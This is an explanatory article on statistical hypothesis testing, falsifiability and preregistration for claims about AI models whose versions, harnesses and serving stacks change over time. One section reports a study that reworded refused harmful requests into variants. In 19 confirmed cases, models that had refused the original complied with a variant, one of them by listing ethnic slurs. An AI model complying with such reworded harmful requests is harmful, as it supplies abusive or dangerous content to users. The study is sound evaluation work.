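# Hypothesis testing for claims about AI models that change over time

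## Models, versions and hypothesis tests

Hypothesis testing is a statistical method for checking a claim against data. The tester states the claim exactly, works out which results would be unlikely if it were true, collects data, and rejects the claim if the results are unlikely enough. Statisticians introduced the standard methods in the 1920s and 1930s, and much of empirical science still depends on them.

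Hypothesis tests can check many claims about AI models, such as that an assistant refuses dangerous requests or that last month's update made it worse at arithmetic. But the standard tests rely on the model staying the same during testing, and commercial models often don't. A provider may retrain a model, replace it, rewrite the software around it or switch it off, and the name customers use may stay the same through much of this.

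### How a language model produces an output

A language model continues text. Its *weights* are numbers, often billions of them, set during training. The model uses the weights and the text so far to compute a score, called a logit, for every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary. Software turns the scores into probabilities, draws one token at random according to them, adds it to the text and repeats this until the reply is complete.

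The *temperature* controls how much chance enters the draw. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, give the usual formula. If token i has logit z_i, the probability of drawing it at temperature T is

P(i, T) = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Take a toy case in which a reply can only begin with "Sorry", and refuse, or with "Sure", and comply, and in which "Sorry" has the higher logit by 4.6. At a temperature of 1, "Sure" comes up about once in 100 draws. At 0.5 it comes up about once in 10,000, and at 2 about once in 11. The weights are the same in all three cases.

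An assistant can refuse a request at ten o'clock and comply with the identical request at eleven, even though nobody has changed the model. Lowering the temperature does not remove all the variation, because the servers add some unintended randomness. One bad answer shows that bad answers are possible, but estimating how often they occur requires statistics.

Users never interact with a model's weights alone. Every reply is also shaped by a *system prompt*, a block of instructions that the operator places ahead of the user's text. Chauvin and colleagues recount three incidents in 2025 in which users of Grok, xAI's assistant on the social network X, received replies under a modified system prompt. Two were attributed to rogue employees and the other to a bad update. The system prompt is part of the *harness*, the software through which people use or test a model, which also supplies tools,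 manages memory and retries failed steps. According to OpenAI's *Changelog*, in November 2026 the company released healthcare configurations that pair some of its existing models with a harness for clinical questions. A test of the ordinary configuration would not show how the clinical one behaves.

The *serving stack* is the hardware and inference software that turn weights and a request into an output. Each request also has *settings*, which can be chosen or left at their defaults: temperature, reasoning effort (how much intermediate text the model generates before it answers), a token budget and the number of attempts. Defaults can change between versions. GPT-5 used medium reasoning effort by default, GPT-5.1 used none, and GPT-5.5 went back to medium, so a tester who compared GPT-5.1 with either of the others at default settings would have compared a model that does not reason before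 answering with one that does. The available choices also differ between models. According to Anthropic's *Models overview*, Claude Sonnet 5.5 accepts a setting that turns off the reasoning before an answer but rejects the setting that turns off reasoning altogether. The number of attempts can matter more than any of these differences. If each independent attempt has a 1 per cent chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is about 10 per cent in ten attempts and 63 per cent in a hundred.

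### Versions and aliases

A *version* is one fixed set of model weights. Providers often offer a version under a dated identifier, called a snapshot, such as gpt-5-2025-08-07. An *alias* is a name that the provider may point to a different version at any time. OpenAI's alias chat-latest points to the model ChatGPT currently uses for most subscribers. In the second half of 2026, OpenAI changed that model on 6 August, 7 October and 24 November. Google changes the version behind gemini-flash-latest with every new release, after two weeks' notice by e-mail.

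The form of a model's name does not reliably show whether it is an alias or a fixed version. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* explains that claude-sonnet-4-5 is an alias for the most recent dated snapshot of that model, whereas claude-sonnet-4-6, which has the same form, is a fixed version. Anthropic promises not to change the weights or configuration behind a fixed version. However, it does update the request router, the safety classifiers (separate programs that screen for dangerous content) and the sampling logic, and it acknowledges that these updates occasionally alter behaviour slightly.

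### Testing a claim of 1 in 100

Suppose a company claims that its assistant complies with at most 1 in 100 requests for a phishing e-mail, a message that tricks its reader into handing over a password. The assistant complies if its reply contains a message that a fraudster could send unedited. A tester draws 500 requests at random from a very large pool, sends each one once in a fresh conversation, and counts how often the assistant complies.

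The *null hypothesis* is the statement that researchers assume for the test and try to reject, here that the compliance rate is at most 1 per cent. The *alternative* is that the rate is higher. Safety claims usually state that a quantity is no greater than a particular amount. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) point out in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* that one can test a statement of this form just as one can test "no effect", which is what people often take "null" to mean.

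If the true rate is 1 per cent, the highest the claim allows, the tester should expect about 5 compliant replies in 500. Before starting, she decides to reject the claim if she counts 10 or more. She calculates the probability of this happening at a true rate of 1 per cent using the binomial distribution, which gives the probability of each count when every trial has the same chance of success. The result, about 3 per cent, is her test's *false alarm rate*, the probability of rejecting a null hypothesis that is true. Her limit was the conventional 5 per cent, and a cut-off of 9 would have exceeded it, with a false alarm rate of nearly 7 per cent.

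*Power* is the probability that the test rejects the null hypothesis when a stated alternative is true. The power here is 93 per cent if the true failure rate is 3 per cent, but only 54 per cent if it is 2 per cent, double what the company promised. The tester would therefore miss a breach of that size almost half the time. With 1,000 requests and a cut-off of 16, she would catch it about 85 per cent of the time. A report that an assistant "passed" therefore means little without the number of trials and the failure rates they could have detected.

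Suppose she counts 12. The *p-value* is the probability of a result at least this extreme if the null hypothesis and every other assumption of the test were correct. Here it is the probability of 12 or more in 500 at a true rate of 1 per cent, which is about 0.005. The count is past the cut-off, so she rejects the claim.

Her best estimate of the rate is 12 in 500, or 2.4 per cent. A *confidence interval* is the range of true rates that the data would not lead her to reject. At the conventional 95 per cent level, hers runs from about 1.2 to 4.2 per cent. If many testers compute such intervals under valid conditions, at least 95 per cent of the intervals will contain the true rate. This does not mean that her particular interval has a 95 per cent probability of containing it. The interval is usually more useful than the verdict, since a regulator might treat a rate of 1.2 per cent differently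 from one of 4.2 per cent.

The p-value of 0.005 is calculated by assuming that the company's claim is true, so it does not mean that the claim has a 0.5 per cent chance of being true, or that there is a 0.5 per cent chance that luck produced the result. Readers often get this wrong. Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues (2026), in *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, reviewed 55 studies with more than 15,000 participants and found the confusion in every group, including people who teach statistics.

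The two probabilities can be far apart. Suppose an auditor applies the 10-in-500 rule to a hundred such claims. Ninety are true, each with a rate of exactly 1 per cent, and ten are false, each with a rate of 2 per cent. The rule will reject about 3 of the true claims and about 5 of the false ones. Roughly a third of the rejected claims are therefore true, even though the false alarm rate is only 3 per cent.

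A high p-value does not show that the company's claim is true either. If the tester had counted 6, the p-value would have been about 0.38 and she would not have rejected the claim. But the confidence interval would have run from about 0.4 to 2.6 per cent, which includes a rate twice the one the company promised.

### One unchanging process

All the figures above depend on the assumption that the trials are independent draws from one unchanging process. The trials are independent if the outcome of one does not affect the chances in another, and the process is unchanging if the chance of compliance stays the same from the first request to the last.

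Independence can fail even when the model doesn't change. Suppose the tester saves effort by writing 50 requests and sending each one ten times, at a temperature so low that the ten replies always agree. She then has only 50 independent observations, but her test counts 500. If the model complies with just one of the requests, she gets 10 compliant replies, which is enough to reject the null hypothesis. If the model complies with 1 per cent of all possible requests, the chance that her 50 include at least one of these is about 40 per cent, which is her real false alarm rate.

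Greenland and colleagues argue that a p-value tests all of its assumptions together. A very small p-value indicates that at least one assumption is probably wrong, but not which one. These assumptions even include how results came to be published. For example, a tester who runs five batches of 500 and reports only the worst has a false alarm rate of about 15 per cent. With AI models, the assumption of an unchanging process is especially suspect, because the process can change through no fault of the tester's.

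Suppose the tester uses an alias and the provider re-points it to a different version halfway through. She might find 1 compliant reply in the first 250 trials and 11 in the next 250. The total is still 12 and the software still prints a p-value of 0.005, but the estimate of 2.4 per cent fits neither version. The observed rate was 0.4 per cent before the switch and 4.4 per cent after. If she never learns of the switch, she will report a moderate problem, when the first version had hardly any problem and the second had a serious one.

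*The conditions change.* On 25 September 2026 OpenAI fixed a fault in image encoding that had degraded how GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna handled pictures. The model names did not change, and the company advised customers who use images to rerun their evaluations. In February it had made GPT-5.2 about 40 per cent faster by altering the inference software, without changing the weights. There is no evidence that this changed the model's answers, but an outsider would have had to test for that. In the phishing example, a stricter safety classifier in front of the model could halve the compliance rate overnight with no change to the weights.

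Providers may also make changes they don't announce. Chauvin and colleagues queried 189 model endpoints (addresses to which customers send requests) every hour for more than four months and flagged 37 suspected changes. They flagged none on the 19 OpenAI endpoints in the sample. They had no independent record to check these results against, and their method cannot distinguish a new model from new infrastructure. When they asked four of the providers about earlier suspected changes, two did not reply and two declined to give details. The 37 suspected changes are best read as unexplained shifts.

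*The tester's access changes.* OpenAI has scheduled gpt-5-2025-08-07 and o3-2025-04-16 for shutdown on 11 December 2026. After that, an outsider who doubts a published failure rate for either version generally won't be able to run new trials of that version unless OpenAI agrees to provide dedicated capacity. Access can also narrow while a model is still on sale. Users cannot set the temperature of GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, so outsiders cannot use it to repeat a test that requires a temperature of 0.5.

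### What a claim can be about

Whether a change invalidates a test depends on what the claim was about. In the claim "The assistant complies with at most 1 in 100 such requests", "the assistant" could refer to any of three things.

A claim about a *version* concerns one fixed set of weights under stated conditions: "The snapshot gpt-5-2025-08-07, with no system prompt and default settings, complies with at most 1 in 100 of these requests." The tester has to discard trials that reached any other version, because they are not evidence about this one.

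A claim about a *service*, such as "ChatGPT complied with at most 1 in 100 of these requests during November 2026", covers whatever the provider supplies under that name during the stated period, including any updates. For example, OpenAI updated GPT-5.5 Instant in ChatGPT on 28 May 2026 and kept the name, so someone who used it all month used it both before and after the update. If the tester spreads her 500 trials at random over the whole period, each trial is a draw from the mixture that users received, and 2.4 per cent is a sensible estimate of the average for the period. If she runs them all in the first week, it is an estimate for that week only.

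A claim about a *class* concerns a kind of model, including models that nobody has built yet. An example is "No language model can keep its compliance with such requests down to 1 in 100." A single counterexample refutes a universal claim. Trott's *Who's afraid of the null hypothesis?* illustrates this with the black swan that disproves "all swans are white". One version shown to stay under 1 in 100 refutes the claim about language models, and the claim stays refuted after the provider retires that version. A single counterexample would also refute the opposite claim, that every language model stays under 1 in 100, but no amount of testing could establish it, because some of the models it covers do not exist yet.

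## What a claim must state before evidence can refute it

The philosopher Karl Popper based his account of science on an asymmetry. One counterexample refutes a universal claim, as a black swan refutes "all swans are white", but no number of favourable cases proves it. In his view, a claim is scientific only if some possible observation would contradict it, a property he called *falsifiability*. The encyclopedia article *Falsifiability* explains that if a hypothesis implies a prediction and the prediction turns out false, the hypothesis is false too, because a true statement cannot imply a false one. If the prediction comes true, the hypothesis has passed that test but may still fail another.

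"Our assistant is safe" implies no specific prediction. When the assistant writes a phishing e-mail, the company can reply that "safe" never meant perfect, and it can say the same after the hundredth e-mail. Evidence could refute the claim "Our assistant complies with at most 1 in 100 requests for phishing e-mails" because it states a maximum rate.

*A Falsificationist Account of Artificial Neural Networks* (2022) recounts Popper's view that "non-reproducible single occurrences are of no significance to science". Refuting a hypothesis requires a second hypothesis that describes a repeatable effect and contradicts the first. By this standard, a screenshot of one bad reply is weak evidence. The statement "this version complies with this request about three times in ten" is much stronger, because other people can check it.

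Claims about rates don't fit the scheme exactly. An assistant with a true compliance rate of 1 per cent could, though it is extremely unlikely, comply with all 500 of a tester's requests, so no result strictly contradicts the claim. *Possibility-theoretic statistical inference offers performance and probativeness assurances* (2023) points out that, in general, limited data can never meet Popper's strict standard, and that statistical tests exist to fill the gap. The tester's cut-off of 10 in 500 will sometimes refute a true claim, but she knows how often to expect that.

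### Mossel's argument about models that reason

Mossel (2026), in *LLMs, Reasoning and Plagiarism*, argues that claims about reasoning in language models fail Popper's requirement. The paper's earlier title, *The Refutability Gap*, is a good name for the problem. Mossel's targets are reports that a model reasoned its way to new science or mathematics, when it may instead have reproduced somebody's work from its training data. The part of his argument that concerns changing models rests on three premises:

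1. A scientific claim must be refutable.
2. To refute a claim, other people must be able to repeat the experiment behind it.
3. Providers continually update most major models, so even the original team may be unable to repeat its experiment.

For decades, philosophers have disputed the first premise as a definition of science. But the argument requires only that a claim compatible with every possible result is useless for predicting what a model will do, whether or not we call it science.

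The second premise is too strong, because some claims about a model can be refuted without running it again. If a team reports that a model has proved a theorem, mathematicians can check and recheck the proof line by line, and a gap in it refutes the report. Two of Mossel's own examples are similar. In 2022 DeepMind reported that its system AlphaTensor had discovered superhuman algorithms for multiplying matrices, and Kauers and Moosbauer then showed that standard search methods could find some of them. A 2023 study credited another system, GNoME, with 2.2 million new crystal structures, and Cheetham and Seshadri showed that many of these were unstable or trivial variations on known compounds. The critics worked from the published results and didn't need to rerun either system.

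Anyone with an archive of 500 replies can re-score them and dispute the count of 12, but the archive doesn't show what the next 500 replies would contain, so a critic who doubts a *rate* usually needs new trials. An archive can also leave out how a result came about. Mossel complains that researchers rarely publish the full transcript or the failed attempts. Without the transcript, a reader cannot tell how much of a discovery the scientist supplied in the prompts, and if the failed attempts are missing, one success in a thousand tries looks like one success in one.

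The third premise is true of an alias but false of a fixed version for as long as that version is available. Anyone can keep a copy of openly released weights and run it in ten years' time. Mossel mentions IBM's Granite models, for which the company has also released the training data and procedure. Providers of closed models keep dated snapshots available for a limited time. OpenAI's gpt-5-2025-08-07, for example, will have been available for about sixteen months when it shuts down. The deadline is inconvenient, but researchers can repeat an experiment on such a snapshot until then.

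Mossel's argument about hidden training data is stronger, though it has little to do with updates. In principle, one earlier paper is enough to refute "This result is new", but "The model reasoned its way to this result" is harder to refute. Even if no earlier paper turns up, the source might still be in a private part of the training data, perhaps in another language or formulation. Mossel therefore wants developers who credit any discovery to an AI system to publish the training code, a searchable copy of the training data, the model itself and the full transcript. He says no major commercial model except Granite has public training data.

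Claims about reasoning are hard to test, but they can be tested indirectly if someone first states what we should observe when a model reasons. If a model only retrieves answers, its performance should drop when someone alters a familiar problem. Mirzadeh and colleagues changed the names and numbers in a set of school arithmetic problems and, by Mossel's account, saw performance collapse. A model that reasons should not show such a collapse, so the result counted against the claim of reasoning.

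### What would refute each form of claim

How much an update matters depends on the form of the claim.

| Form of claim | Example | What would refute it | What an update does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has done | "In May, version A proved this theorem unaided." | A gap in the proof, or a transcript in which a person supplied the main idea | Nothing. The proof and transcript stay as they were. |
| Does at a stated rate | "Version A answers 90 per cent of these questions correctly." | A random sample whose confidence interval excludes 90 per cent | The new version needs its own sample. Once the provider withdraws version A, outsiders cannot collect another sample from it. |
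| Never exceeds a bound | "In November the service complied with at most 1 in 100 of these requests." | A count too high to blame on chance or, if the bound is zero, one confirmed case | An update during November falls within the claim. One in December does not affect it. |
| Improved | "Version B makes at least a tenth fewer errors on these tasks than version A." | A comparison whose confidence interval excludes a reduction that large | A later version C is irrelevant. Withdrawing A or B leaves only stored outputs to compare. |
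| Cannot | "No language model can solve this puzzle." | One model that solves it without having seen the answer | Every new version is another chance to refute the claim. |

The table omits plain "can" claims because no finite amount of evidence refutes them. One success proves that version A can solve the puzzle, but after any number of failures the next attempt might still succeed. A refutable claim must also state a success rate and a level of *elicitation*, the effort put into getting a model's best performance. "Version A solves this puzzle in at least 1 in 10 attempts with this prompt" is refutable because, if it were true, fifty independent attempts would all fail only about once in 200 times.

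### The Duhem problem

Even a precise claim can survive a failed prediction. The French physicist Pierre Duhem pointed out in the early twentieth century that a hypothesis rarely implies a prediction without auxiliary assumptions, such as that the instruments work. If hypothesis H and assumptions A together imply an observation O, and O fails to appear, then H and A are not both true, but we can't tell from logic alone which to give up. Greenland and colleagues describe the statistical form of this problem when they warn that a p-value tests all its assumptions at once.

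Suppose our tester counts 12 compliant replies in 500 and says that the company's claim is false. The company might answer that her requests were unlike those of real users, that she had turned the reasoning effort down, that she counted harmless templates as phishing e-mails, or that she tested a version it has since replaced. Any of these could be true. For example, a tester who gave GPT-6 Sol charts to read just before 25 September 2026 might have blamed the model for errors caused by OpenAI's faulty image encoding. Critics of AI can defend their claims in the same way. If someone claims that language models cannot plan and is shown one that does, they can reply that it must have memorised the answer.

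The philosopher Imre Lakatos developed a way to judge such replies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016) describes it as a radical revision of Popper's criterion. In Lakatos's account, scientists in a research programme hold a core of ideas fixed and surround it with a "protective belt" of auxiliary assumptions, which they may change when predictions fail. A change is *progressive* if it leads to new predictions, at least some of which come true, and *degenerating* if it only covers up the existing problem.

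When Uranus strayed from the path that Newton's theory predicted, astronomers kept the theory and supposed that an unknown planet was pulling on Uranus. They calculated where the planet should be, looked there, and found Neptune in 1846. They tried the same with Mercury, whose orbit also differed slightly from the prediction, and proposed a planet called Vulcan. Nobody found it, and Einstein's theory eventually explained Mercury's orbit without it.

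"You tested an outdated version" is a good defence if the company adds that the current version complies with fewer than 1 in 100 of the same requests and lets the tester check. The company has then conceded that the old version broke the claim and has risked being wrong about the new one. The reply is a bad defence if the company gives it every time and never commits itself to anything about the current version. This is a practical danger because models can be updated faster than they are tested. OpenAI's updates to chat-latest in the second half of 2026 came seven to nine weeks apart, so anyone whose test takes ten weeks to run and publish would always be criticising an outdated version.

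Lakatos did not say how long people may keep explaining away evidence against a research programme. According to Godfrey-Smith's lecture notes, *WITT 2020 slides 14 Frameworks* (2020), Lakatos thought it acceptable to protect even a degenerating programme for a while, since it might recover. That may suit physicists who can wait decades, but it is little use to a regulator who has to decide this month.

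The philosopher Deborah Mayo's idea of *severe testing* is easier to apply to a single result. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) summarises it: a claim gains credibility by passing a test that would very probably have detected a flaw if there had been one. For a rate, this becomes a calculation. If the tester counts x compliant replies, the severity with which the claim "the rate is below r" has passed is

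severity = P(more than x compliant replies, if the true rate is r)

Suppose she had counted 6 in 500. If the true rate were 3 per cent, she would have counted more than 6 about 99 per cent of the time, so the claim that the rate is below 3 per cent has passed a severe test. The same calculation gives a severity of 87 per cent for "below 2 per cent" and 24 per cent for "below 1 per cent", which is roughly what the company promised. The count therefore gives the company's claim hardly any support, though it strongly supports the weaker claim that the rate is below 3 per cent.

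The tester can also put the defence to a severe test. If the company blames the wording of her requests, she can ask it for better ones and run another 500 trials with the same cut-off of 10. If the excuse is wrong and the true rate is still 3 per cent, she has a 93 per cent chance of finding out. A reasonable rule is to accept an excuse provisionally if the person making it names a result that would make them withdraw it, and someone can look for that result.

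*The Combinatorics of Falsification and Hypothesis Testing* (2022) objects that Mayo's account of severe testing gives no general method for calculating how probable the data would be if the hypothesis were false. This matters little for a claim about a rate, because the tester can calculate the probability of the data under each rate she cares about. But it is a serious obstacle to testing the claim "the model reasons". Nobody knows what scores to expect from a model that doesn't reason, so nobody can calculate how likely such a model would be to fail the test.

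### Rewriting a vague claim

Suppose a developer advertises that its model "reasons at graduate level in the sciences" and cites a high benchmark score. *Validating Claims About AI*, a Stanford policy brief by Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025), describes three steps for checking such a claim. The reader first decides whether the claim is about a directly measurable *criterion*, such as accuracy at arithmetic, or an abstract *construct*, such as intelligence. The reader then writes out exactly what the developer claims about that criterion or construct, and finally asks whether the evidence supports the claim.

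For the last step they list five kinds of validity:

- Content validity: does the test cover all the relevant cases?
- Criterion validity: do its results agree with an established standard?
- Construct validity: does it measure the thing it is supposed to measure?
- External validity: do its results hold in other settings?
- Consequential validity: does it take account of what happens when people act on the results?

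Their main example is GPQA, a benchmark of 448 graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, on which experts with PhDs score about 65 per cent. They judge that a high score mostly supports the claim that a model can answer multiple-choice questions of this kind. It gives weaker support to a claim about specialised scientific questions in general, because the benchmark leaves out other fields and open-ended answers. It largely fails to support a claim about general reasoning. They call these ratings subjective, and another reader might rate the claims differently. None of the five questions covers which version of the model produced the score, so anyone testing a changing model has to add that question.

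A testable version of the advertisement might read:

> The version model-a-2026-06-01, with no system prompt, no tools and default settings, correctly answers at least 70 per cent of the questions in a pool of 5,000. University examiners in biology, physics and chemistry wrote the pool in 2026 and have not published it. The questions require written answers, and the model gets one attempt at each. Two examiners mark every answer without knowing its source, and an answer counts as correct only if both pass it. A result of 264 or fewer correct answers in a random sample of 400 questions refutes the claim.

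The arithmetic works as in the phishing example. If the true rate is exactly 70 per cent, the model will get 264 or fewer right just under 5 per cent of the time. The test will refute the claim 99 per cent of the time if the true rate is 60 per cent, and about 68 per cent of the time if it is 65 per cent.

The new claim is much less striking than the old one, but evidence can refute it. Most of its wording is there to rule out excuses. Because the claim names the version and fixes the settings, the developer can't say later that the tester used an old version or should have chosen a higher reasoning effort. Critics can hardly say that the model memorised the answers, since nobody had published them. A developer that would rather make a claim about its service could name a month instead of a version, and the tester would then spread her 400 questions over that month.

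The claim no longer includes the word "reasons". To restore it, a developer has to argue that written examination answers measure reasoning. This is a question of construct validity, which a larger sample won't settle.

### Preregistration

A cut-off of 264 protects readers only if they know the tester chose it before she saw the results. In *preregistration*, researchers deposit a public, time-stamped plan of their hypotheses, methods and analyses before they collect data. Its main purpose is to prevent *p-hacking*, which means trying one analysis after another until a test rejects the null hypothesis. Reporting only the worst of five batches raised the phishing tester's false alarm rate from 3 to about 15 per cent.

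Language models make p-hacking very easy, because a new prompt costs a few cents and takes seconds. In *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, Vaccaro (2026) tested whether models show anchoring, the human tendency to shift an estimate towards a number they have just seen. She varied the model, system prompt, question and other details across 2,430 combinations. The models anchored strongly in some combinations, did not anchor in others, and moved away from the number in still others. A researcher could have supported any of these conclusions by reporting only the combinations that fit it.

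Vaccaro's template for a plan includes the exact version identifier and date of access, the full text of every prompt, the settings, the rules for retries and refusals, the statistical test, and the result that will decide the question. It also includes how many prompts and models the researcher tried beforehand. In *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026), the researchers fixed their pass criteria before they generated any data, and their software stopped the run if a provider returned a version identifier other than the registered one. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) applies the same idea to the design of the test itself. Its checklist covers whether the people who built the test registered its design first and which claim they meant it to support.

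One objection to preregistration is that a researcher can run the whole experiment before registering it. Vaccaro replies that a signed statement and a record of earlier trials make lying riskier, though she accepts that dishonest researchers can still lie. Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, propose that researchers register the plan along with a rule for which future models qualify, then run it on the first qualifying model released afterwards. This prevents them from tuning a prompt on that model before they register. In their sample, the median wait for a new model would have been about ten days.

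Two tasks had no real effect to find. In the first, models looked for AI-written text among 100 peer reviews from 2020, all presumably written by people. In the second, models judged which of two days of food records contained fewer calories, and the later day was lower about half the time. The tests covered 20 models and 11 combinations of prompt and settings. When a combination produced a false effect on one model, the effect disappeared on the next model in 17 of 23 cases in the first task and 32 of 44 in the second. In a run preregistered in March 2026, 6 of 7 false effects disappeared.

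The food result is less impressive than it looks. Thomas and colleagues counted a false effect whenever a model picked the later day in at least 53 of 100 cases. Coin tosses would reach 53 about 31 per cent of the time, so a false effect due only to luck would fail to recur about 69 per cent of the time, close to the observed 73 per cent. The protocol evidently removes lucky results, which is useful, but it is less clear how well it would stop a researcher who had found a prompt that really biases models.

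Their protocol works when a researcher uses the model as an instrument, for example to classify reviews, or when the claim concerns a whole class of models. It cannot test a claim about one existing version, because the next model is a different system.

A registered plan also cannot keep a model available or unchanged. The provider may retire the version halfway through the experiment, forcing the researcher to depart from the plan. Rubin (2024) argues in *Preregistration Does Not Improve the Transparent Evaluation of Severity* that once a procedure permits unplanned departures, its false alarm rate is unknown, and readers can judge its severity no better than if there had been no plan. This seems too harsh, since readers can at least see the departure and ask why it happened. But Rubin is right that the stated 5 per cent false alarm rate no longer applies. The remedy is to write the likely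 departures into the plan. Researchers can work out the error rates of a rule such as "If the provider withdraws the version before trial 400, we will stop and report no verdict."

Rubin also points out that preregistration does not increase severity as Popper defined it. Popper's measure compares how probable the evidence is with and without the hypothesis, given background knowledge, regardless of how the researcher chose the evidence. Mayo's measure does depend on that choice, and is the better guide when a researcher can try 2,430 combinations in an afternoon.

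### Testing the claims in system cards

Developers describe a new model's tests, limits and expected behaviour in a document called a *system card*. *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models* (Moshood, Bolante and colleagues, October 2026) examined how far outsiders could check the safety claims in two system cards, Anthropic's for Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's for GPT-5.5. The team's software extracted 178 candidate statements from sections on self-harm and mental health, violent and other harmful content, and fairness. Three researchers judged 56 of these to be claims. The rest included plans, sample prompts and descriptions of test methods.

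The researchers then checked whether anyone could test each claim by sending prompts and reading the replies. They ruled out claims about a single component, such as a safety filter apart from the model, and claims about internal behaviour or a testing process that users cannot observe. They accepted any remaining claim that contained a measurable rate or that some prompt could objectively confirm or contradict. This left 29 of the 56 claims, with 20 of 31 for Claude Opus 4.8 and 9 of 25 for GPT-5.5.

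A claim that is testable in principle still needs a suitable test. The researchers searched SORRY-Bench, a public collection of requests that models ought to refuse, and found relevant requests for 17 of the 29 claims. They also identified 11 claims that a model would contradict by complying when it should refuse, and found relevant requests for 9 of them.

The researchers sent each model 97 requests from the collection. Claude Opus 4.8 refused 94 and GPT-5.5 refused 93. Software then reworded the requests into 1,836 variants, and three automatic classifiers voted on whether each reply was a refusal. The classifiers flagged 312 cases in which a model had refused the original request but complied with a variant. The researchers reviewed all 312 and confirmed 19.

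In about half of the flagged cases the rewording had removed the harmful intent, and in many others the reply gave no real help. In a sample of 150 variants, 89 per cent kept the original intent, compared with 28 per cent of those the classifiers flagged. This is probably because a model should answer a request that has become harmless, so a search for failures also collects broken tests. The Duhem problem had a definite answer here, because the assumption that a variant still asked for the same thing was often false for the flagged variants. An evaluator who trusted the classifiers would have reported sixteen times too many failures.

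The researchers report that the 19 confirmed cases contradict 6 of the 9 claims, but whether they do depends on what the claims meant. In its card, Anthropic notes that Claude Opus 4.8 sometimes declined questions it could have answered on BBQ, a benchmark for social bias, and adds that this "does not produce unfair or stereotyped outputs". The researchers' counterexample was a reply that listed ethnic slurs, and the model gave such a list again in all four reruns. The list refutes Anthropic's sentence if that sentence covers everything the model writes, but has no bearing on it if it covers only answers to BBQ questions, and the wording allows both readings. The three researchers agreed only moderately about which claims an act of compliance would contradict, scoring 0.457 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

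Another documented claim is that models will "occasionally comply with extreme misuse attempts". A harmful reply confirms it, but because the claim gives no rate for "occasionally", it is hard to think of a realistic result that would refute it.

The researchers recorded that they used the snapshot gpt-5.5-2026-04-23 at medium reasoning effort, so a later update to GPT-5.5 would not invalidate their findings about that snapshot. They report no observed counterexample to the three surviving claims, but do not call those claims verified. They reviewed only the replies that the classifiers flagged, so they would have missed any harmful reply misclassified as a refusal.

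## Checking that two trials tested the same system

A version identifier such as gpt-5.5-2026-04-23 records which system a tester requested, but the system that answers can change while the identifier stays the same. When the tester in the phishing example combines 250 trials from Monday with 250 from Thursday, she assumes that the same system answered all 500.

### Three levels of sameness

"The same system" can mean at least three things:

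- *The same weights.* Both trials reached the same version.
- *The same output distribution.* For every prompt in the test, each possible reply has the same probability in both trials.
- *The same behaviour on what the claim concerns.* The outcome named in the claim has the same probability in both trials, whatever else has changed.

Let P(y | x) be the probability that Monday's system gives reply y to prompt x, and Q(y | x) the probability that Thursday's does. The output distributions are the same if P(y | x) = Q(y | x) for every prompt and every reply. For the phishing claim, the behaviour is the same if both systems are equally likely to comply with a request drawn at random from the pool.

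If the output distributions are equal, any rate counted from the replies, including the compliance rate, is also equal. No other inference from one level to another is safe.

Identical weights can produce different distributions of replies if the harness or the serving stack differs. Chauvin and colleagues recount three incidents in which Grok's system prompt was modified. Comparing weights would not have revealed these changes. Testing xAI's API might not have revealed them either, because the modified prompts were used on X.

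Different weights can also produce the same distribution. For example, swapping two of a model's internal units along with all their connections would move many of the weights, but the model would still compute the same thing apart from rounding.

Finally, systems with different distributions can still share the behavior that a claim describes. An update might change every refusal from "I can't help with that" to "Sorry, I won't write this" and leave the compliance rate at 1 in 100. Almost every reply would be different, but the update would not affect whether the company's claim is true.

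Outsiders cannot inspect closed weights, so they have to test one of the other two levels, the compliance rate or the replies as a whole. To pool Monday's trials with Thursday's, the tester only needs the compliance rate to be the same on both days. But compliance is rare, so she learns little about the rate from each request. Looking for any difference in the replies often takes fewer requests.

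### Randomness that nobody intended

An unchanged model can give different replies to the same prompt even with *greedy decoding*, in which the software always takes the token with the highest score instead of drawing one at random.

Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the total. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits. It adds 0.004 to 1.00, gets 1.004 and rounds this to 1.00. Adding another 0.004 gives 1.00 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.008, and the total of 1.008 rounds to 1.01.

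*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) describes how this affects language models. A server processes many customers' requests together in a *batch*, and the size of the batch can affect the order of the additions, so the same prompt can get slightly different scores depending on how busy the server is. Different chips and software versions also add numbers in different orders. Some models send each token through only a few of their many sub-networks, called experts. If an expert has limited capacity, other customers' requests can also affect which experts process a given token.

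These differences are tiny, but they can decide which of two nearly tied tokens the software picks, and the rest of the reply then builds on that choice. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment by Horace He and Thinking Machines Lab that ran one prompt 1,000 times through Qwen-3-235B with greedy decoding and got 80 different outputs. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) sent 100 prompts to several providers of two open models and to their own copies, also with greedy decoding, and never got an exact match.

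On fixed hardware, engineers can remove much of this variation by using software whose arithmetic doesn't depend on the batch. But providers often use several kinds of hardware, so an outsider has to compare output distributions statistically.

### A fault in 0.8 per cent of requests

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults in the company's serving stack that made Claude's answers worse in August and early September 2025. One of them began on 5 August, when Anthropic's software started sending some short requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for a forthcoming feature that allowed inputs of up to a million tokens. This fault affected about 0.8 per cent of requests at first. It became much more common after a routine change on 29 August to how the company distributed traffic, and affected 16 per cent of requests in the worst hour, on 31 August.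 About 30 per cent of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one message misrouted.

These figures are compatible because two of them count requests and the other counts users. Someone who sends 45 independent requests, each with a 0.8 per cent chance of going to the wrong server, has a 30 per cent chance of being affected at least once.

Suppose an outsider had sent 100 independent requests in early August. The chance that none of them reached a wrong server is

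(1 − 0.008)^100 ≈ 0.45

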